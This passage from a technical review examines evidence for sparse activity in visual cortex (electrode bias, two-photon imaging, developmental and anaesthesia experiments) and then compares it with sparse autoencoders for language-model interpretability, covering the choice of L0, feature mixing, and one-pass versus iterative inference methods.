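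Lifetime and population sparseness can also differ, though less sharply, in codes for natural images. Principal components analysis puts most of the variance into a few units, which respond strongly to nearly every image, so its population sparseness can be higher than that of Gabor-like filters. Theorists often call Gabor-like filters sparse because their responses have high lifetime kurtosis, but this doesn't imply that few filters respond to each image. The averages of the two measures must be equal if the units are statistically independent, but cortical neurons are not.

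### Neurons that electrodes miss

For decades, physiologists recorded from cortex by slowly advancing a metal electrode until they found a neuron firing vigorously. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, a review of firing rates, points out that this method favours fast-firing neurons. Hundreds of neurons lie within range of the electrode's tip, so having to search for a fast-firing one suggests that they are uncommon. The review cites a suggestion that more than 90% of cortical neurons are silent.

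Analysing the recordings adds to the bias. An electrode picks up spikes from several neurons, and software separates the neurons by the shape of their spikes. The software needs tens of spikes to identify a cell, according to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, so it misses neurons that fire only a handful of times. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* estimates that a single electrode is close enough to detect about a hundred neurons, yet experimenters usually report fewer than ten. Silent neurons could explain the gap, but so could tissue damage from the electrode or electrical insulation by the probe.

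Recordings that miss the less active neurons can greatly overestimate the share that respond to a stimulus. If an electrode detects only the most active 10% of neurons, and 20% of those respond to a particular image, the experimenter would conclude that 20% of all neurons respond, when the true share could be as low as 2%.

Some methods avoid the problem by selecting cells regardless of whether they fire. In juxtacellular recording, the experimenter places a fine pipette against a cell and can inject current to confirm that it is able to fire. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports 190 such recordings from the rat dentate gyrus, a region next to the hippocampus, and 163 were from silent neurons.

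Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, reviewed less biased recordings from primary sensory cortex and concluded that a minority of neurons fire most of the spikes. Neurons in the upper layers fire less than those in the middle and deep layers, so a measurement from one layer can't represent a whole area. Barth and Poulet also found that activity in the upper layers is not sparse at all below the threshold for firing. Many neurons there receive input that changes their voltage without making them fire, so the claim that activity is sparse applies to the spikes a neuron sends, not the input it receives.

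### Recordings from V1

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They made movies by moving a circular window across a photograph the way a monkey's gaze moves, with pauses and rapid jumps. The window was one to four times as wide as the neuron's classical receptive field, the region in which a stimulus can make the neuron fire.

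| Window width, in receptive fields | Mean lifetime sparseness | The same, averaging responses within each pause | Kurtosis of pooled responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 42% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 45% | 10.2 |

The percentages are values of the Treves–Rolls index. Neurons often fired a burst after each jump and then adapted, which accounts for part of the sparseness, but the index still rose with window size when Vinje and Gallant averaged responses over each pause. The image around the receptive field suppressed responses about 4.5 times as often as it enhanced them. It also made neurons respond less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to the movie frames as a vector, and found that the surrounding image raised the average angle between pairs of vectors from 51 to 67 degrees. An angle of 90 degrees would mean that the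 two neurons never responded to the same frame.

This would be expected if V1 neurons compete to represent the same piece of an image, as the units of a sparse coding model do. But the kurtosis in the last column comes from pooling the responses of neurons recorded in separate sessions, so it is only an estimate of how a population responds to a single image. Vinje and Gallant also found no significant difference in sparseness between natural movies and sequences of random gratings. They concluded that V1 has a sparse code matched to the structure of natural scenes, but the grating result suggests that other stimuli with strong orientations can produce equally sparse responses.

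An animal's eye movements also affect how sparse the measured activity is. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, recorded 217 V1 neurons in macaques. When an image was flashed in front of a fixating monkey, 53% of the neurons responded, compared with 86% when the monkey explored the image freely. Lifetime sparseness also rose during free viewing, though the increase was significant only in the upper layers. More neurons can therefore respond even while individual neurons become more selective.

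#### Imaging whole populations

Two-photon imaging can show most of the neurons in a small patch of cortex at once. The neurons contain an indicator that brightens when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports using this method on 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another. The monkeys looked at a fixed spot while 2,250 patches of natural scenes appeared for one second at a time, each at least three times. Earlier work in rodents had used an indicator that saturates at high firing rates, which can make a population look less sparse than it is. Tang and colleagues chose one whose response is linear between 10 and 150 spikes per second.

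For each image, they counted the neurons that responded at more than half of their own maximum across the whole image set. The average was 6.0 neurons (0.49% of those recorded) in one monkey and 4.1 (0.42%) in the other. Most neurons responded strongly to at least one image. An earlier study of auditory cortex in awake rodents used a method that also detects quiet cells, and inferred that natural sounds drive fewer than 2% of neurons above 20 spikes per second.

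Tang and colleagues also measured lifetime sparseness and found that the average neuron exceeded half its maximum response for 0.49% of the images in one monkey and 0.41% in the other. These figures must match the population figures, apart from rounding, because both averages count the same pairs of neuron and image and divide by the number of possible pairs. Tang and colleagues nevertheless present the match as a result. The responses to each image, ranked from strongest to weakest, always had a sharp peak, which is better evidence of population sparseness.

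A share of 0.5% is also compatible with widespread weaker activity. If all neurons have the same maximum, 0.5% of them reach it, and the rest respond at a fifth of it, then the share above half-maximum is 0.5%, but the Treves–Rolls index is only about 0.07, close to the value for a uniform response. If the rest were silent, the index would be above 0.99.

To see whether the weaker responses matter, Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images the monkey had seen. With all the responses, the decoder was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, compared with 0.04% by chance. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses to each image, accuracy was 28% and 21%, about half as high. Removing only those responses also cut accuracy by about half, and removing the strongest 5% cut it to close to zero. To reach 99% of its full accuracy, the decoder needed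 the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and the strongest 30% in the other.

The strongest responses therefore carry far more than their share of the information, but a decoder that uses only these responses loses much of the population's information. The 0.5% in the decoding test is also not directly comparable to the 0.5% in the neuron count, because Tang and colleagues ranked responses by absolute size for the decoder. When they instead ranked each response relative to the neuron's own maximum, the decoder needed the top 1.5% to reach half the achievable accuracy.

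#### Mouse cortex

Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, showed mice 200 natural images while imaging V1, typically about 560 neurons at a time. They counted a neuron as responding to an image if its average change in brightness was statistically significant and larger than 10%. By this criterion, 2.5% of neurons responded to each image in anaesthetised mice and 1.5% in awake mice, but 85% and 82% of neurons, respectively, responded to at least one image. In the anaesthetised mice, any two images shared about 5% of their responsive neurons.

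Poor recordings did not cause these low percentages, since each direction of a moving grating activated 12.5% of the same neurons. But only 49% of the neurons responded to any of the gratings, while 85% responded to natural images. An experimenter who had shown only gratings might have classed many more neurons as silent.

Here too, the apparent sparseness depends on the measure. The average population sparseness in the anaesthetised mice was only 0.36 on the Treves–Rolls index. If 2.5% of the neurons had responded equally and the rest not at all, the index would have been about 0.98. The index includes every weak response, while the count excludes those that fail its criterion.

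Yoshida and Ohki then used a linear model to reconstruct each image from the neurons' responses. On average the reconstruction was best with about 20 highly responsive neurons, and adding the others made it worse. In the macaque results, weaker responses improved decoding, possibly because the task was different. Yoshida and Ohki's reconstructions were rough, with a typical correlation of 0.33 between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction, whereas the macaque task was to tell apart 2,250 images, which may depend on finer differences. The decoder may also explain part of the deterioration, because a decoder that could give uninformative neurons a weight of zero would not get worse when they were added. Neither experiment measured which responses the neurons downstream of V1 use.

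Some researchers think "sparse" is the wrong description of cortical activity. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a study of neurons that signal by firing both more and less than usual, describes visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse. It cites findings that single V1 neurons have moderate lifetime sparseness, with wide variation between neighbours, and that sparseness does not increase between V1 and V4, a later visual area. Complex cells, which respond to an edge anywhere in their receptive field, respond to a large share of natural images. The claim that cortical activity is sparse is therefore well supported for strong responses in the upper layers of V1, but much less so for V1 as a whole or for responses of all sizes.

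### Testing for optimisation without a reference value

Even a precise measurement of sparseness doesn't show whether cortex is sparser than it would be without any pressure to be sparse. Any selective neuron is inactive for most stimuli, so some sparseness follows from selectivity alone. Zylberberg and colleagues, who built the SAILnet model, noted that there is no obvious absolute standard for how sparse cortex should be.

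One possible standard comes from information theory. A neuron with a fixed average firing rate carries the most information when its rates are exponentially distributed. *Dual-feature selectivity* cites recordings from V1 and from inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, in which spike counts roughly followed an exponential distribution. Such neurons would be using their spikes efficiently without being as sparse as possible.

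Berkes and colleagues tested for changes in sparseness, which avoided the need for an absolute standard. If the visual system learns to make its activity sparse, sparseness should rise with visual experience and fall when something disrupts the circuits that maintain it. They checked these predictions by training a sparse coding model with 48 units on small patches of natural images. Sparseness rose as the model learned, and it fell when they weakened the connections between units after training.

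They illustrate the role of these connections with one input y and two units, where y = x₁ + 1.3x₂. If y is 2 and there is no noise, infinitely many pairs of activities reproduce it, but the sparsest are (2, 0) and (0, 1.54). The connections let an active unit suppress the other. When the connections are weak, both units respond to the same input, which makes the population less sparse.

#### Ferrets during development

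Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets watching scenes from a movie. The ferrets ranged in age from about 29 days, when they had just opened their eyes, to 151 days, when they were adults. All three measures of sparseness fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. Responses at different electrodes also became more dependent on one another with age (a correlation of 0.73), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cortex learns to remove redundancy.

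Each electrode recorded the combined spikes of several neurons, which makes responses look less sparse than those of single cells. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between conditions. Their argument depends on each electrode picking up a similar number of neurons at every age, which is less certain in a growing brain than in an adult one.

#### Rats under anaesthesia

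The second experiment used three adult rats and 39 recording units in total. The rats watched a two-minute movie filmed from the head of someone walking in the woods, first awake and then under four levels of isoflurane, a gas anaesthetic. Earlier studies had suggested that low doses of isoflurane mostly preserve visual input to cortex but disrupt signals within cortex and from higher areas. If the disrupted signals normally keep V1 activity sparse, anaesthesia should make it less sparse.

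Instead, all three measures rose significantly with the dose. Berkes and colleagues tested these differences by analysis of variance and did not report correlations as they had for the ferrets. To check that visual information still reached cortex, they showed the rats a flashing screen. Anaesthesia weakened both the response to the flashes and the background activity, but the ratio between them did not change significantly.

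The fall in firing rates could also explain the rise in the Treves–Rolls index, because removing background spikes raises the index even if selectivity stays the same, as in the example with four neurons. But activity sparseness rose too, and Berkes and colleagues describe that measure as insensitive to adding a constant to the rates. The lower background is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

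The mouse results seem to show the opposite, since Yoshida and Ohki found that fewer neurons responded to each image in awake mice than in anaesthetised ones. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because the two groups consisted of different mice with different calcium indicators, and the ranges overlapped.

Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness. They also concluded that anaesthesia may have inflated some earlier estimates of sparseness, although Vinje and Gallant's animals were awake. They suggested that V1 combines the evidence in a small part of an image with an interpretation of the whole scene. Signals from neighbouring neurons and higher areas would then make V1 responses more dependent on one another and less sparse, as Berkes and colleagues observed in older ferrets and in awake rats.

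### A reply based on homeostasis

In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) challenged the interpretation of the ferret experiment. They used SAILnet, whose units regulate their own average firing rates (homeostasis). The target rate and the model's other settings determine how sparse the network is after training, but it can start out more or less sparse than that.

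Zylberberg and DeWeese trained two networks of 250 units that differed only in their initial state. One began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so it was very sparse at first and became less so as it learned. The other began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, and became sparser as it learned. For a closer comparison with the ferret recordings, they summed the activity of random groups of eight units. Both networks ended up similarly sparse and reproduced the shapes of 250 macaque receptive fields about equally well.

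The same thing can happen in Olshausen and Field's original model. If its dictionary elements start with small values, the model needs large coefficients to reconstruct an image. The penalty on large coefficients then switches off units that would improve the reconstruction only slightly, so activity is very sparse at first. As the elements grow to their normal size, the coefficients shrink and more units become active. Starting with large elements reverses the trend. Changing only the initial size of the elements in the published code made sparseness rise or fall.

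The reply shows that the ferret data do not rule out a sparseness objective, because a system can lose sparseness while it learns a sparse code. Positive evidence for such an objective in ferrets would require an independent reason to think that young ferret cortex begins sparser than its target. The reply also makes the claim that cortex has this objective harder to test. If sparseness can either rise or fall during learning, the direction of change does not show what the system optimises, as Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge.

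Homeostasis does not explain the rat result, because it describes how a network approaches a target over a long period of learning, whereas the anaesthetic changed sparseness in brains that had already matured. Zylberberg and DeWeese concede that differences between awake and anaesthetised V1 may be a further challenge for sparse coding, along with complex cells and the growing dependence between neurons in older animals. The rat result is therefore the stronger evidence against active optimisation, although it comes from only three animals and assumes that isoflurane disrupts the relevant circuits while sparing the visual input.

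### The number of active latents is a setting

The modeller chooses a parameter that determines how sparse these V1 models will be, as with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers call an SAE's average number of active latents per token L0. Some SAEs set L0 directly by keeping only the k largest coefficients, while others control it through the weight of the sparsity penalty. An analyst who sets k to 80 will find 80 active latents per token in any data, including random noise. So the fact that only 0.1% of latents are active in some of He and colleagues' SAEs does not by itself show that the language model's representations are sparser than those of macaque V1.

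The percentage is arbitrary too, because the analyst also chooses the total number of latents. Doubling the dictionary while keeping 80 latents active halves the percentage without changing the language model. In cortex, the denominator is a number of cells that exist independently of the recording.

Testing whether a language model's activations are sparse means checking whether they have a sparser description than comparable data without sparse structure. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They fitted sparse dictionaries and compared several ways of estimating the number of active features. Counting nonzero coefficients gave overestimates, because a fit may include many tiny coefficients. An alternative is to divide the sum of the coefficients by the largest one, which gives 3.02 instead of 5 for coefficients of 2, 2, 2,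 0.02 and 0.02. They mainly used a related measure, the normalised loss, which also penalises the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

On artificial data made from known sparse components, the normalised loss was close to the true number of active components up to about 20, but levelled off above that. It also distinguished sparse data from three artificial datasets that were not sparse. Deng and colleagues then applied it to token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any further processing, from small BERT, TinyStories and GPT models. The normalised loss was much lower for all of these embeddings than for random Gaussian vectors. In four BERT models, activations were sparsest in the first and last layers.

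This is better evidence for the activity claim than an SAE's L0, because the comparison with Gaussian vectors could have contradicted the claim. It shows that the activations have structure that a sparse dictionary can exploit. But interpreting the measure as a number of features requires assuming that the activations are sums of a few features. Deng and colleagues also studied models far smaller than current ones, and their measure would be unreliable if a large model had hundreds of features active at once.

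### Setting the number too low or too high

Until recently, most researchers treated the choice of L0 as a trade-off between a simple description and an accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that the wrong L0 can also make an SAE learn the wrong dictionary.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest experiment, activations are sums of five features at right angles. Each feature is active 40% of the time, so on average two are active. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from it, and the elements for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, the elements acquired a negative component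 instead.

A simplified case shows why this happens. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature F but too few latents to include one for feature G, and each feature is either 0 or 1. F is active in half of the inputs. G is active in 60% of the inputs that contain F and in 20% of those that don't. The SAE can add a constant to every reconstruction, and the best constant for G is 0.4, which gives an average squared error of 0.24. If the element for F also includes 0.4 of G, and the constant falls to 0.2, the SAE reconstructs G as 0.6 when F is present and 0.2 when it is absent, which reduces the error to 0.20. The latent for F now represents a mixture, even though a correct latent for F was available. If G were less common when F is present than when it is absent, the best mixture would contain a negative amount of G, and if the two were independent, mixing would not help.

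Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used a larger artificial dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18 it learned some mixtures of features but still had many correct latents, and with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 5 the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and here they would reject the correct dictionary.

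Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that also uses artificial data with known features, provides further evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction, but Matryoshka SAEs, which train a nested series of dictionaries, recovered the features best. This pattern held when the features were made rarer and the SAEs' L0 was lowered to match.

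Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary elements. Elements that mix features tend to share components, so they overlap more than pure features do. In the artificial data with 50 features, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. An SAE with a separate activation threshold for each latent also settled near 11 across a wide range of penalty weights, which suggests that the data can partly determine L0 under some training methods.

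They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which involve predicting a labelled property of the text from a few latents. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for larger models. The targets of 80 and 160 that He and colleagues used for Qwen3 are also below 200, although the best value may differ between models and dictionaries.

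An L0 that is too low can also distort interventions. Amplifying a latent that mixes several features would push the model towards a combination that may never occur in ordinary text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain disappointing results from attempts to control models with SAE latents, though they did not test it.

The figure of 200 is a rough guide rather than a measurement of how many features these models use at once. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the overlap stayed low over a broad range of L0, so the overlap could be used to rule out very low values but not to find a precise optimum. Its agreement with the benchmark was also weaker at high L0. A dictionary may not have a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 in another layer, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, possibly because a single activation threshold was too low for some and too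 high for others.

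## Competition between components and the one-pass encoder

Setting the number of active latents leaves open which ones should be active. When dictionary elements overlap, an input that contains one of them also partly matches the others, so the right coefficient for each element depends on the coefficients of the others. Sparse coding models resolve this by letting the elements compete over many steps, whereas an SAE computes all its coefficients in one pass. If the one-pass encoder is the main reason SAEs miss features, a better encoder should recover many of them.

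### Explaining away

An example from Berkes and colleagues shows why competition is necessary. Two units with coefficients x₁ and x₂ represent a single input, y = x₁ + 1.3x₂. When y = 2, many pairs of coefficients satisfy the equation, and the sparsest are (2, 0) and (0, 1.54). Both have one active unit, but a penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours (0, 1.54) because its sum is smaller.

Suppose instead that each unit responds in proportion to how well its element matches the input. The responses are 1 × 2 = 2 and 1.3 × 2 = 2.6, so both units are active. Together they reconstruct 2 + 1.3 × 2.6 = 5.38, more than twice the input, because neither unit's response depends on the other's. For the answer to be sparse, activity in one unit must reduce activity in the other.

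Statisticians call this effect explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely, and because rain would explain the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely. A method that evaluates each cause separately would miss this, because the wet roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler.

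### The locally competitive algorithm

In 2008 Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed a network, the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), that explains away through inhibition between units. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's voltage, and an output aᵢ, comparable to its firing rate. For nonnegative outputs and elements of length one, the equations are

τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼaⱼ

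aᵢ = max(uᵢ − λ, 0)

As in Olshausen and Field's model, bᵢ is the dot product of element i with the input, and Cᵢⱼ is the dot product of elements i and j. The time constant τ sets the speed. The network works as follows:

1. The drive bᵢ pushes each unit's state towards the value it would reach if no other unit were active.
2. A unit stays silent until its state crosses the threshold λ, and then its output is the amount by which the state exceeds λ.
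3. Each active unit inhibits the others in proportion to its output and to the overlap between their elements. Silent units inhibit nothing, and elements at right angles don't affect each other.

For example, take the elements d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), which have an overlap of 0.8, and an input equal to d₁. The drives are 1 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1, a single pass would give outputs of 0.9 and 0.7, which wrongly includes d₂. In the LCA, both units also become active at first, and the second unit's output climbs to about 0.28. But the first unit's output keeps growing and inhibits the second, whose output drops to zero after about 11 time constants. The final outputs are 0.9 and 0. The first is below the true value of 1 because the threshold subtracts 0.1.

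These final outputs minimise the same kind of loss used to train an SAE. The LCA therefore finds the best coefficients for each input separately, given the dictionary.

### Surround effects in V1

Competition also changes what a model of V1 predicts about single neurons. Stimuli outside a V1 neuron's receptive field often affect its response, which wouldn't happen if the neuron only applied a fixed filter to its receptive field and then a threshold. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, tested whether the LCA could account for such effects. They trained an overcomplete dictionary on natural scenes, selected 72 units whose receptive fields fitted well within the image patch, and simulated published physiology experiments on them.

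One of these effects is end-stopping, in which a neuron responds to a short bar but less to a longer one. In the model, a short bar matches the unit's own element best. Other elements match a longer bar better, and their units suppress the first unit. The model also reproduces surround suppression, in which the response to a striped patch falls as the patch grows beyond the receptive field. At low contrast the competing units are less active, so the patch can grow larger before suppression sets in, as it can in real neurons. The effects also include suppression by stripes at a different angle. Zhu and Rozell used the same settings throughout rather than tuning the model to each effect.

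They also compared the strength of surround suppression across the population. In cats, many neurons show almost none and the rest vary widely, and the model had a similar distribution. In macaques, an index of suppression differed by an average of only 0.06 between low and high contrast, compared with 0.02 in the model. The model's receptive fields grew at low contrast by an average factor of 1.16, which is less than physiologists usually report.

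These results support sparse coding better than the shapes of receptive fields do, because the model learned its dictionary from images and had no term for any surround effect. But they show only that competition is sufficient to produce the effects. Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that an earlier model with a different objective had reproduced nearly all of them. Some laboratories have found much more surround suppression than others, and the model could match those results too with settings that made it sparser, which makes the model harder to refute. The study also compared responses, not connections, so it doesn't show that V1 neurons inhibit each other in proportion to the overlap of their receptive fields. Berkes and colleagues found that sparseness rose in rats under anaesthesia, which counts against the idea that such competition keeps V1 sparse.

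### What one pass can compute

An SAE's encoder is a single linear map followed by a threshold, so no latent's value affects any other. But the encoder weights need not equal the dictionary elements. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that the interference one feature causes in another's latent depends on the overlap between the latent's encoder weights and the first feature's dictionary element, not on the overlap between the two features' dictionary elements.

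This freedom is enough to solve the two-element example without competition. Encoder weights of (1, −1.33) for the first latent and (0, 1.67) for the second give exactly 1 and 0 when the input is d₁, and 0 and 1 when it is d₂. These weights make the encoder more sensitive to noise, because each latent's weight vector has a length of 1.67 instead of 1. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when the input is noisy and features are either on or off, a single pass of this kind cannot compute the exact probability that a feature is present if its element partly overlaps with another.

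*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that with an overcomplete dictionary, one pass through any encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU fails even without noise. Amortisation here means doing the heavy computation for inference once, in training, so that each new input needs little. The amortisation gap is the difference between the coefficients that a shared encoder produces and the best ones that a separate search for each input could find.

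The three elements at 120 degrees from the first section illustrate the proof. Suppose an encoder gives the right coefficients whenever at most two elements are active, at any strength. Its first latent must equal 1 for both d₁ alone and d₁ + d₂, so d₂ has to contribute exactly 0, and so does d₃. But the three elements sum to zero, so their contributions under a linear map must also sum to zero, while 1, 0 and 0 sum to 1. An offset doesn't help, because the latent has to be correct at every strength. In general, the encoder would need as many independent responses as there are features, and a linear map from m dimensions can provide only m.

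The proof rules out a one-pass encoder that is exactly right for every sparse input, but not one that is nearly right for most of them. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier theorems guarantee good recovery for typical inputs if the encoder starts close enough to the true dictionary. The proof also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

The limitation matters more when many features are active at once relative to the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues summarise theoretical results in which the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of active features for a purely linear readout, but roughly in proportion to the number of active features for sparse optimisation. For a million features with 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions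 and sparse optimisation about 920, and gives 4,096 as a typical width for a language model. Both estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to one. An SAE's threshold also makes it more capable than a purely linear readout.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. They matched each feature to a latent, then averaged the correlations between true and inferred coefficients, so a perfect score is 1.

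- When they gave the encoders the true coefficients to learn from, an encoder with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than an SAE encoder.
- When they supplied the true dictionary, a separate search for each input did best.
- When the methods had to learn everything, full sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others. Searching with a dictionary that an SAE had learned was no better than using the SAE's own encoder.

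O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders on a layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019: an SAE, the LCA, and an encoder with one hidden layer. Each had 16,896 dictionary elements, and the LCA took 100 steps per batch. To score the latents, a second language model tried to predict from a written description when each one would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and the LCA, and 0.83 for the encoder with one hidden layer. So the more powerful encoder made latents easier to describe, but competition didn't. They attribute the LCA's result to poor tuning, which is plausible but untested.

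An older result suggests how many steps a fast encoder needs. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun turned a fixed number of steps of a standard iterative sparse coding algorithm into the layers of a network. Each layer receives the input and the previous layer's coefficients, so later layers can correct earlier ones, and training adjusts all the weights. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 to 20 such layers match a solution that otherwise takes more than 100 steps. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) conclude from this work that an SAE's encoder is probably too simple to learn the usual sparse coding solution, even from correct examples.

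### The true dictionary and the learned one

These results would suggest replacing the SAE's encoder and keeping its dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 features. They used FISTA, an algorithm that at each step adjusts all the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them towards zero. Like the LCA, it can switch off an element that it activated earlier.

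| Method of inference | Dictionary | Correlation with true coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA | True | 0.95 or higher |
| FISTA | Learned with FISTA in the training loop | About 0.75–0.95 |
| SAE encoder | Learned by the SAE | About 0.15–0.4 |
| FISTA | Learned by the SAE | About 0.15–0.4 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that FISTA was nearly perfect with the true dictionary at every size they tested, so superposition had not destroyed the information. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA did no better than the SAE's encoder because the dictionary's elements pointed in the wrong directions. Starting FISTA from the SAE's coefficients made no difference. They conclude that the bottleneck is learning the dictionary rather than inferring the coefficients.

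The poor scores in the table are for SAEs with ReLU and similar thresholds, so they are weaker evidence against SAEs in general than they appear. At the smaller sizes, these SAEs activated about 90% of their latents when only about 10% of the features were active, so they were hardly sparse. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of latents, did far better. With 100 features, their elements had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and they reached a correlation of about 0.87.

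With 5,000 features, every method failed, including dictionary learning with FISTA. A TopK SAE activated about 10 latents, the right number, but only 3% of them were correct. Lack of data may explain part of this failure. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training samples with 10 active features each, so each of 10,000 features would appear only about five times on average. Researchers train SAEs for language models on millions or billions of tokens. But in the test with 100 features, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 100,000 improved ReLU SAEs only marginally, while dictionary learning with FISTA was nearly perfect with 1,000 samples.

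There is no true dictionary to compare with on real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could label texts from the coefficients. On Gemma-2-2B, dictionary learning with FISTA averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. Iterative inference is thus feasible at this scale and slightly more accurate than the SAE, but barely more accurate than the raw activations.

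### Matching pursuit and accidental overlap

Matching pursuit is a simpler way to make elements compete. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced it as an SAE encoder. At each step, the encoder selects the element that best matches the residual and subtracts that element's contribution from it. When two elements overlap, selecting one therefore removes the part of the input they share from the other's score.

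Unlike FISTA, matching pursuit doesn't correct earlier coefficients when it selects another element. Suppose two elements have an overlap of 0.8 and true coefficients of 1 and 0.5. Matching pursuit selects the first and gives it 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, which includes some of the second element's contribution. The second then gets only 0.18.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates a guarantee that the reconstruction improves as matching pursuit proceeds. One-pass encoders lack this guarantee, but it holds for any dictionary, whether or not its elements correspond to features. Given enough steps, the reconstruction converges to the point closest to the input that the dictionary can represent, and even a random overcomplete dictionary can usually represent every point.

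*SynthSAEBench* packed its artificial features into fewer and fewer dimensions, which increased the accidental overlap between them. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better, but its elements matched the true features less well. Every other type of SAE reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit probably improved because more overlap makes it more likely that some element will happen to reduce the residual, and matching pursuit selects that element whether or not its feature is present. One-pass encoders can't exploit these coincidences as easily, which may be why they have been hard to outperform in practice.

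One-pass SAEs can also reconstruct well without finding the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE reproduced 67–73% of the variance of artificial activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features that had generated them.

*SynthSAEBench* also suggests that SAEs are sometimes limited by their training rather than by the form of their encoder. Classifiers trained with the correct labels detected the more common features with an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best SAE reached about 0.88. Each classifier is a linear map followed by a threshold, like an SAE latent, so a one-pass encoder with the right weights could have detected these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs did not learn those weights.

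### Competition during training

Replacing the encoder after training cannot undo the original encoder's effect on the dictionary. Olshausen and Field's learning rule uses the current coefficients to update the dictionary, so wrong coefficients move its elements in the wrong directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that further training can partly reverse such errors. When they continued training a TopK SAE's dictionary for 100 features, using FISTA to compute the coefficients, the correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds.

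Vafaii, Olshausen and colleagues changed both inference and learning. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and infers on-or-off features through repeated competition. It also gives larger updates to the dictionary elements for rare features, which otherwise learn slowly because they are seldom active. On artificial data, it recovered the dictionary more accurately than SAEs did, and its advantage grew with the overlap between features. Experiments without the competition confirmed that it contributed to this advantage.

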